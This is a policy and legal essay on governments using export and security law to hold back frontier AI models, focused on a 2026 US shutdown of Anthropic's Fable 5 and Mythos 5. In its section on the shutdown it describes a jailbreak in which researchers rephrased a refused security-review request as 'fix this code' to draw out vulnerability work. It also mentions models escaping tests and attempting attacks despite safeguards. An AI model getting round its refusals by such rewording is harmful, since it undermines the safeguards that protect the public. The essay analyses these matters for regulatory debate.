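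The code of practice is clearer. Companies that sign it agree to send an initial report within five days of establishing that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The code can't extend the Act to tests the Act excludes, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that a real break-in was too minor to report.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) complain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators concentrate on the terms of model release and neglect deployment, although the July failure was one of containment. This criticism fits the US export controls better than the AI statutes, since SB 53 expressly covers internal use and the EU Act covers at least some development activity. But the statutes set the reporting threshold too high, because an agent's break-in to a company's systems shows that its developer couldn't contain it, even if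 the break-in causes no lasting harm.

### Chinese security law

China has no general AI statute and regulates AI largely through cybersecurity, data-security and internet rules. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Sun describes the amended law as adding duties on AI governance, but Article 20 is closer to a statement of policy, since it does not require developers to test models or report incidents. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst network-security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for all network operators, including AI companies.

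China controls releases most directly through its 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which rest partly on the Cybersecurity Law. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this works as a licence. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but made it generally available only on 31 August, after receiving approval.

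China's national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass. China is the clearest case of security law deciding which models reach the public, and it also shows how broadly officials can interpret "security".

### Announcement No. 48

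On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which contains two measures on technology exports. The first is a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The ministries took comments on it until 15 November, and it has no force until they adopt it. The second, a duty to register certain exports of the same technologies, took effect immediately and lasts until the final catalogue replaces it.

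The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would restrict AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws, which means that exporters would need a licence. According to Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

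- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft also covers models trained on sensitive Chinese data. It would restrict those trained on what the state calls "important data" and prohibit those trained on "core data". It sets separate thresholds for AI agents, such as the ability to break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps.

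The ranking condition is unusual because a model could become free to export by falling out of the top ten. It also covers models that the other tests do not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but Rong places it in the top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion.

However, the draft would have little effect on most of these models because it excludes technology already public. The published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt, while ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed, would be restricted. Developers would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies") reports that they would get it automatically.

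Automatic licences put the lightest control on the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts. Automatic licences make sense if China's main aim is to keep its models popular abroad, but they do little to keep hacking ability away from criminals.

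The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the draft's limits in an interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) ("Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on the catalogue"). The draft covers transfers of restricted technology from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Toronto would count as a transfer, although a Chinese company using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Letting the customer use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count. Lutnick took the opposite position on remote use of Fable 5 in June.

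The registration duty covers four situations: transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing its use abroad, a foreign party gaining ownership or control of it, and any other case the ministry specifies. Exporters decide for themselves whether they are covered. Those that are must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. The announcement sets no waiting period and no standard for refusal, so for now exporters only have to inform the government.

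Registration is easy to mistake for approval. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) refers to an "approval" for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but the account it cites, which is linked to state television, reported on 22 October only that the two companies had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Registration could still become licensing in practice if officials object informally and companies wait, but there is no public evidence of this yet.

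China's stated reasons for its technology controls go beyond hostile hackers. The spokesperson also spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control and keeping AI under human control. But the controls apply when technology changes hands or crosses a border, so they would not require a developer in Hangzhou to report a model that had escaped from its own test.

Commercial rivalry also helps explain the proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, ties it to China's competition with Washington. Rong links the proposal to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the purchase in April 2026 after a security review of foreign investment, and Manus abandoned it in August. The new duty to register a change of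 control should give officials earlier warning of such deals.

### The UK

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, operates without an AI statute. It tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access or block a release.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend existing network-security duties to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to send an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Developing a frontier model would not by itself make a company subject to these duties.

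The response to Mythos Preview also focused on organisations at risk. Sun records a joint statement from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants such principles to come before a British AI bill.

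### Models held back and duties on the books

| | Legal basis | Trigger | Risks named | Who is bound | Strongest remedy | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409; export-control law | Secret threshold for hacking skill; officials' view of an export risk | Cyberattacks; use by foreign military intelligence | Under the order, no developer; under an export letter, its recipient | Licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | The order and export regulations, but not the review framework or threshold |
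| California, New York and Illinois | State AI statutes | In California, 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In California, mass-casualty weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Safety frameworks and, in California, model reports; California keeps incident reports confidential |
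| EU | AI Act | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Broad systemic risks, including misuse and loss of control | Providers of models on the EU market | Withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Summaries of training data; most safety documents go only to regulators |
| China | Cybersecurity, data and foreign-trade law | Launch of a public service; export of listed technology | Forbidden content, malicious code and loss of control | Service providers and technology exporters | No public launch without filing; export bans if the draft is adopted | The rules and draft thresholds, but not companies' full assessments |
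| UK | Agreements with developers; network-security law | A developer's consent; running an essential service | Misuse and loss of control in testing; disruption of services in law | Operators of networks and services | No power over a model's release | Test results that the institute chooses to publish |

Governments have held back more models under security law than under statutes written for AI. The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and federal officials delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. China requires approval before any public chatbot launch. The American states have no comparable power, and the Commission has not publicly used its own. But the American record consists of two episodes in one summer, and privacy regulators can also interrupt access to a leading model, as Italy's did in 2023.

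In the West, AI statutes impose far more duties on developers, at least on paper, than security law does. Executive Order 14409 requires nothing of a developer, and export law applies only to particular transactions. Under the California and EU laws, a company such as OpenAI has to assess its models and report serious incidents even when no official is worried about a particular release. These laws also cover dangers other than foreign adversaries. Enforcement is the weak point, since the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

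The claim that security law is the main route to regulating frontier AI holds for release decisions in the United States and for most Chinese regulation. It does not hold for the EU, where the same AI statute contains both the power to withdraw a model and the duty to evaluate it. It also fits Britain poorly, because the AI Security Institute's mandate gives it no legal control over developers. In the United States, no statute requires developers to give the federal officials who can stop a release the safety information that California collects, and California can't stop a release itself.

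## The argument from speed

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged governments to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" before the risks of AI compounded. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that he wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The case for using security law starts from the same worry about slow government. It has three premises:

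1. Dangerous capabilities can arrive before a legislature acts.
2. Officials can use existing security powers at once.
3. Quick use of those powers reduces the danger.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, by midnight | Under 7 hours |
| Same letter | Commerce lifts the controls, 30 June | 18 days |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April 2026 | Executive Order 14409 signed, 2 June | 56 days |
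| Order signed | Deadline for directives and the clearinghouse, 2 July | 30 days |
| Order signed | Deadline for the benchmark and framework, 1 August | 60 days |
| SB 53 introduced, 7 January 2025 | In force, 1 January 2026 | 359 days |
| EU AI Act proposed, 21 April 2021 | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 5 years, 3 months |

### Can a legislature keep up?

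By 5 May, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites a British government test that supports this. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten tries, and Mythos Preview did so in three. No legislature is likely to write and pass a law on frontier models in four weeks, so the premise about capabilities holds. The US government had those four weeks only because Anthropic chose to withhold its model.

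The EU figure overstates how slow legislatures have to be. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act became law in August 2024, so the last two years of the interval were a phase-in period that the legislators chose.

California was much faster. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025). Its main provisions took less time, because the bill began as a measure on public computing and whistleblowers. Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53* (2025) records that the bill's author expanded it in July 2025 to cover the transparency of frontier developers. The governor signed it 83 days after the amendments of 8 July.

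But the legislature had already debated SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed, for much of 2024, and the expert group he then set up delivered its final report in June 2025. Speed also required concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists those the bill's author made to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on amendments printed the week before.

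SB 53 therefore shows that a legislature that already has a draft and an expert report can pass a modest law within months. That pace would still have been too slow for Mythos. A legislature can prepare by creating a power before anyone needs it, as Congress did in 2018 with the export-control statute behind the June letter. The European Commission now has such a power over AI models. Slow legislatures are a reason to have emergency powers ready, but those powers need not come from security law. Senator Mark Warner accepts that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but he asked Congress for a statutory system of testing and approval, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

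### How quickly officials acted

The export letter worked almost immediately. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* by 12:25 the next morning. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that no other tool available to officials would have worked as fast. He explains that the President would have had to declare a national emergency before using emergency economic powers. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping a release, and no American agency can recall software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

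Export law fitted the problem badly. Under the letter's terms, a French hospital's security team lost access but an American criminal did not. Christakis thinks the administration wanted the models offline for everyone, and that the letter singled out foreigners only because export law works that way.

The executive order took far longer to produce results. The deadline for the review framework fell 116 days after the Mythos announcement, and the framework still did not work in practice. On 4 August Forlini found companies reviewing what she called the current draft, and a month later they still did not know how to start a review. The vulnerability clearinghouse was due on 2 July and had launched by mid-July, when the security specialist Katie Moussouris wrote about it.

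A ban can therefore take effect "at once", because it needs little more than a signature. A review also needs staff, tests, secure computers and an agreed procedure, which take months to set up whether an executive order or a statute requires the review.

### What the shutdown fixed

The controls led to changes at Anthropic, most importantly the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. AEI, a conservative think tank, concludes that the Commerce Department "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols". According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that Anthropic denies officials ever genuinely asked it to cooperate. If the official is right, the shutdown probably brought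 the fix sooner.

Anthropic also began drafting a common way to judge jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposes to score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

This could be the most useful result of the episode, because the company and the government had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak justified a shutdown. The Amazon finding would score low on the first point, since weaker models could produce the same results.

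Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, read the Amazon researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes the experiment in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 declined to do a security review. When the researchers changed the request to "fix this code", the models complied, and the researchers turned the answers by hand into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

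Defenders do the same thing every day, so Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Her view warrants some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also advises the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's own account partly supports her prediction. The classifier's extra false alarms come during routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier's success rate of more than 99% therefore measures how reliably Anthropic now blocks something that is mostly useful to defenders.

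Officials may have worried more about a jailbreak that nobody had found yet. Nobody could find or use one during the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. Krikorian, who opposed the shutdown, concedes that an export control can provide "friction and time", but he doubts that this one provided much. In the week of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. He says that the abilities were no longer confined to one American company, though he does not claim that either model equalled Mythos.

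### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. Bracy counted nearly 80 and Krikorian more than 80, while SC Media later found 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. The signatories included Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

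The signatories wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, told SC Media that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He has a point, because if GPT-5.5 can do the same work, both defenders and attackers can switch to it, and the shutdown would have done little good or harm.

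The signatories' best answer is that switching AI suppliers is harder for defenders than for attackers. A bank's security team may need weeks of approvals before it can send source code to a new supplier, while a criminal needs none. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

Even so, the public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Patching flaws was also a bigger bottleneck than finding them. By Anthropic's count, which Krikorian quotes, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%. Losing a flaw-finding tool for 18 days would barely affect that backlog, though losing one that writes and tests repairs could matter more. Firefox's engineers had early access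 to Mythos Preview, and in a single release they fixed 271 bugs it had found.

The more lasting harm probably comes from the new classifier. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that other American developers now feel pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid a similar letter. She gives no figures for the effect on defenders, and the government has published none for attacks prevented. On the available evidence, the shutdown hindered defenders a little and attackers less. The June episode does not support the premise that quick action reduces the danger, though the premise may hold for a more serious flaw.

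### Skills inside the agencies

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation, saying there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). Fortune (2026) partly supports this, reporting that the government's AI Safety Institute lost its first director soon after Trump's inauguration and that the administration restructured the institute and removed "safety" from its name.

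The White House order directed the federal personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists but provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

But Khan's claim is too strong. The government had been testing unreleased models since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. Officials lacked a rule for acting on the results. Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the shutdown followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

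Defenders of the security route can reply that security agencies have information nobody else has. The NSA may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign army is using a particular model, and it can compare a model's hacking with techniques that are still secret. California's Office of Emergency Services can do neither. The NSA's access to this information is a good reason for the order to put its director in charge of deciding which models count as covered.

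The NSA's expertise apparently played little part in June. The agency had received the Amazon finding, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that it was not involved in the decision. The newspaper also reported that some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Consulting the NSA for a day might have revealed that. A statute could also give the agency a role in testing, so the government could use its skills without relying on export controls.

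### First action and correction

Commerce took the models offline in less than seven hours, but it took 14 days to restore partial access to Mythos 5 and 18 days to lift the controls fully. One reason for the slow restoration is that the letter set no test for ending the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had at first described the flaw only verbally, so the company had to work out what it was supposed to fix.

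Eighteen days is still quick for security law. The courts took almost seven months to reach conflicting decisions on the Pentagon's supply-chain measures. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries, added controls on "intrusion software", and the wording accidentally covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the American team that spent years negotiating exemptions.

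AI statutes can also be slow to correct. California's legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general update which developers SB 53 covers. A state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature will have to pass them. The EU Act, by contrast, lets the Commission adjust the Act's computing threshold without a new law.

The evidence suggests that security law speeds up the first action but not its correction, and in June faster correction would have been more valuable. Weaker models could already find the same flaws, so waiting a day or two for expert advice would have added little risk. Each further day offline harmed users and the British testers who had lost access.

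The balance would be different for a model with published weights. Its release may be irreversible, as Lawfare notes, so a restriction imposed a day late may be useless. Yet the government's framework reportedly does not cover such models.

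## The argument about legitimacy: authority, reasons and review

The legitimacy of the security route depends on legal authority, fair procedure and public acceptance, which people often confuse. Officials have legal authority if a statute or the Constitution gives them the power they use. Their procedure is fair if the people affected can learn the reasons, respond to them and get an independent review. A rule has public acceptance if people comply because they think it proper, even if they would have chosen a different one. An action can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Congress could probably let the Commerce Secretary ban a dangerous model without explaining why, but few people would call that procedure fair.

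### Has Congress already given permission?

Defenders of the route can argue that Congress settled the question in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technology and expressly lets officials impose a control by informing a single company. Congress wrote the statute broadly because it could not know which technologies would matter later, and a list of products would have missed frontier models. Under Justice Jackson's framework in the steel seizure case, a President's power is greatest when he acts under such a statute.

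The June executive order needs less authority, because an agency can test a model that its owner offers. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order invokes no statute. Courts would quickly block a mandatory version without statutory authority.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains two recent doctrines that make it harder to extend an old statute to a new subject. One is the major questions doctrine, familiar from the tariff case, which requires clear permission from Congress for powers of great importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the environmental agency had told coal plants to generate less power or subsidise cleaner sources. The Clean Air Act let it set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction", and switching fuels is arguably a system. The Supreme Court still ruled against the agency, because restructuring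 the energy market required clearer authorisation from Congress.

The other doctrine comes from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years before that decision, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide the best reading for themselves. They may still find the agency's view persuasive, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it has been. The Commerce Department would do badly on these tests if it defended the June letter, because the letter gave no legal reasoning and contradicted what the department had told cloud companies for years.

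Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a system for approving AI models would raise a major question, and they conclude that no existing agency has the power to run one. They were writing about a general licensing system, nine months before the letter. The government could reply that a letter about two models is much narrower. However, the letter rests on the claim that remote use of a model is an export, which would cover every American AI service with a foreign customer. A court would probably consider that wider claim as well as the two models.

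Both doctrines are weaker in export cases than they look. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act. The ruling would still have some force because it also drew on the older principle that judges interpret the law. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security and foreign policy, and only three justices applied it in the tariff case.

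The doctrines are therefore a greater threat to a standing licensing system built from export letters than to a single letter about one set of weights. Even Rozenshtein, who found the June letter legally plausible, wrote that Congress would have to supply standards and a defined process if the federal government meant to switch frontier models on and off. Maldonado (2026) makes a similar appeal in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

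### The safeguards that export law removes

A company can normally challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but under section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, most of that Act does not apply in export cases.

| Provision (title 5) | What it normally gives a company | In export-control cases |
|---|---|---|
| Section 552 | A right to request agency records | Still applies |
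| Section 553 | Notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment | Exempt |
| Sections 554, 556 and 557 | A formal hearing, where a statute requires one | Exempt, except for certain penalties |
| Section 555 | Prompt notice of a refusal, with brief reasons | Exempt, except for certain penalties |
| Section 558 | A warning before officials withdraw a licence | Exempt |
| Sections 701 to 706 | Court review of unlawful or arbitrary decisions | Exempt |

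There are sensible reasons for the exemption. If officials invited comments on a new chip control, buyers would stock up before it took effect. A developer that learned of a coming ban on publishing its model weights could publish them immediately. But Section 4821 omits a statement that accompanied the exemption in the previous export statute. The equivalent section of that statute, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, recorded that Congress wanted regulations to appear in draft, with a real opportunity for comment, wherever practicable.

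It does require the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, and to explain why. A private letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so this check does not apply to it either. The public could read the June letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review. In August the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) objected that the June letter had cited an "undisclosed national security concern", and that the department and Anthropic had then negotiated "outside of public view".

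A company can still sue on the ground that officials acted *ultra vires* (beyond their powers). The Supreme Court said in 2025 that such a claim succeeds only if an agency acts entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A company could therefore have the better reading of the export statute and still lose. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx argued in a federal court in Washington that the export rules exceeded the department's authority and denied the company due process. It lost, and lost again on appeal in 2022. *Out of Control*, an article in a Chicago law journal about another export rule, calls court challenges of this kind "relative long shots".

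Constitutional claims offer more opportunity for judicial review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that courts can hear such claims unless Congress has clearly barred them, and section 4821 does not mention them. Due process, for example, generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away liberty or property. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington applied this requirement to a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms on security grounds. The government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

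A company can also claim retaliation. Judge Lin wrote in the August ruling for Anthropic, the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), that the "empty invocation of national security" is not a "blank check" for punishing critics. But a company needs evidence of motive to use this claim. Hegseth announced his motive on social media, which few officials do.

### Is a model speech?

A First Amendment claim could be even stronger, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid expression before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as asking whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge thought a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works met that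 test and blocked its publication. A newspaper then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

A requirement to get a licence before speaking is also a prior restraint, but courts will tolerate it if it has enough safeguards. The licensing official must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

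All this matters only if a model, or the use of one, counts as speech. The closest case on model weights comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts held that source code was speech because programmers use it to communicate with each other, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads. The case ended without a binding precedent.

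Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because nobody discusses a model one weight at a time. They are probably right, although researchers do study published weights. The papers and training code released alongside the weights have a much better claim to protection as speech. A court that found weights partly expressive could still allow a control aimed at what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on posting it.

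Outputs have a stronger claim to protection as speech. A person who drafts a pamphlet with a chatbot is speaking through a tool, and readers have rights too. In 1965, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. Security can still outweigh these rights. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. The government would have an easier case for restricting instructions for breaking into a power station.

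Restrictions on access are the hardest to challenge as censorship. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, and an export letter formally restricts only foreigners. Americans who lose a model as a side effect could claim they have lost a source of information, but a court might answer that they can use another model.

A developer would therefore have a stronger case challenging the procedure than claiming an absolute right to publish. The June letter had no standard for approval, no deadline and no route to a court. If weights are even partly speech, those gaps are serious defects. The government would reply that it is regulating hacking ability, not ideas, and courts require fewer safeguards when a rule does not depend on the content of speech.

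### What opponents of regulation will accept

Security is the only argument for controlling AI since 2025 that opponents of AI regulation in Washington will act on. By June, Axios found Congress "frozen" on AI before the midterm elections, while an administration opposed to regulation was already restricting models. People who want a small state usually still want it to defend the country, so they can support a security rule without changing their minds about regulation.

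Some developers accept a power to stop releases as well. Rozenshtein quotes a June essay in which Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. But he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Krikorian, who has backed several attempts at AI oversight, called export control the "least answerable instrument" that officials had. Much of the opposition concerns the form of the power, above all its secrecy.

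Secret criteria make favouritism easy. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can repair its systems before its rivals can, and the order has no test for who qualifies. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of selection. That is sound advice to a client, and it suggests that connections may matter more than merit. Even well-meaning officials can make arbitrary decisions if they have no standard to apply. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

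The worry about retaliation has more evidence behind it, at least for Anthropic. Lin found that officials had punished the company for its speech, though the appeals court in Washington attributed their actions to the refused contract terms. Hegseth celebrated the June export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Neither proves that Lutnick shared Hegseth's motive, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because there was no published standard against which outsiders could check Fable 5.

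Secrecy could also help large firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Just Security argues that leading firms may prefer official discretion to a statute because they expect to influence the officials. But the two developers whose releases the government held back in June, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the largest, and the framework reportedly leaves open models alone. There is no public proof that officials chose any trusted partner for political reasons, but outsiders would struggle to find such proof while the names are secret.

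### The campaign to publish the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also asked for a copy. Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the document's "evolving nature". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

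On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the President about the public release of the White House's AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups accepted that the government might withhold some parts of the framework, but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing a law.

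Protect Democracy made the same point in legal terms in its complaint: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the scheme's legal authority, and the terms on which companies join the vulnerability clearinghouse. The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined in October to produce the key documents.

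Bot Mutiny sets out the government's grounds for withholding records. The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For the framework itself, it relied partly on Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only properly classified information. But in August a White House official had told Axios that the framework was unclassified. The two positions conflict unless the framework was classified later or the official was wrong.

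The case for hiding the partners' names is stronger. The government took them from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which organisations hold the most capable models. Officials should also keep the benchmark's questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. These reasons do not justify hiding how a company applies, who decides, how partners qualify or how to object.

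Congress has some leverage because it could make disclosure a condition of renewing a 2015 law that keeps expiring. Firms that share software flaws with the clearinghouse rely on that law for protection from lawsuits, and a senior official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

### A small developer gets a phone call

Suppose a 20-person company in Denver has trained a model and plans to publish its weights. Ten days before the release, a Commerce Department official phones to say the model is too dangerous.

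The company will want to know why, and it has few ways to find out. It can't read the framework, see the hacking threshold or demand its model's score. It might compare its model with others CAISI has evaluated, but the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. The company could request records, but Protect Democracy waited 84 days for an answer and received no records.

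The call has no legal force, so the company may publish. It could also sue over the pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which a state commission sent book distributors informal notices about objectionable books and hinted at prosecution. The company would have to show that weights are speech and that the official threatened it, and the threat would be hard to prove because the conversation was not recorded. If the department is serious, it will follow the call with an "is informed" letter before the release date.

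Ignoring a letter can lead to prison, because a wilful violation of export law carries a sentence of up to 20 years. The department also has a stronger legal case here than it had with Fable 5, because anyone abroad who downloads the weights receives the technology itself. The dispute over whether remote access is an export therefore does not arise.

The company's best statutory argument is that the export regulations do not apply to published software. In 2020 the department wrote an exception to keep certain online files for making guns under control, which suggests that other files posted online are not controlled. But the weights are not yet public when the letter arrives, so the exemption may not cover them. A court could accept the company's argument that the exemption would mean little if officials could forbid publication, or the department's argument that companies could otherwise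 escape a control on weights by posting them.

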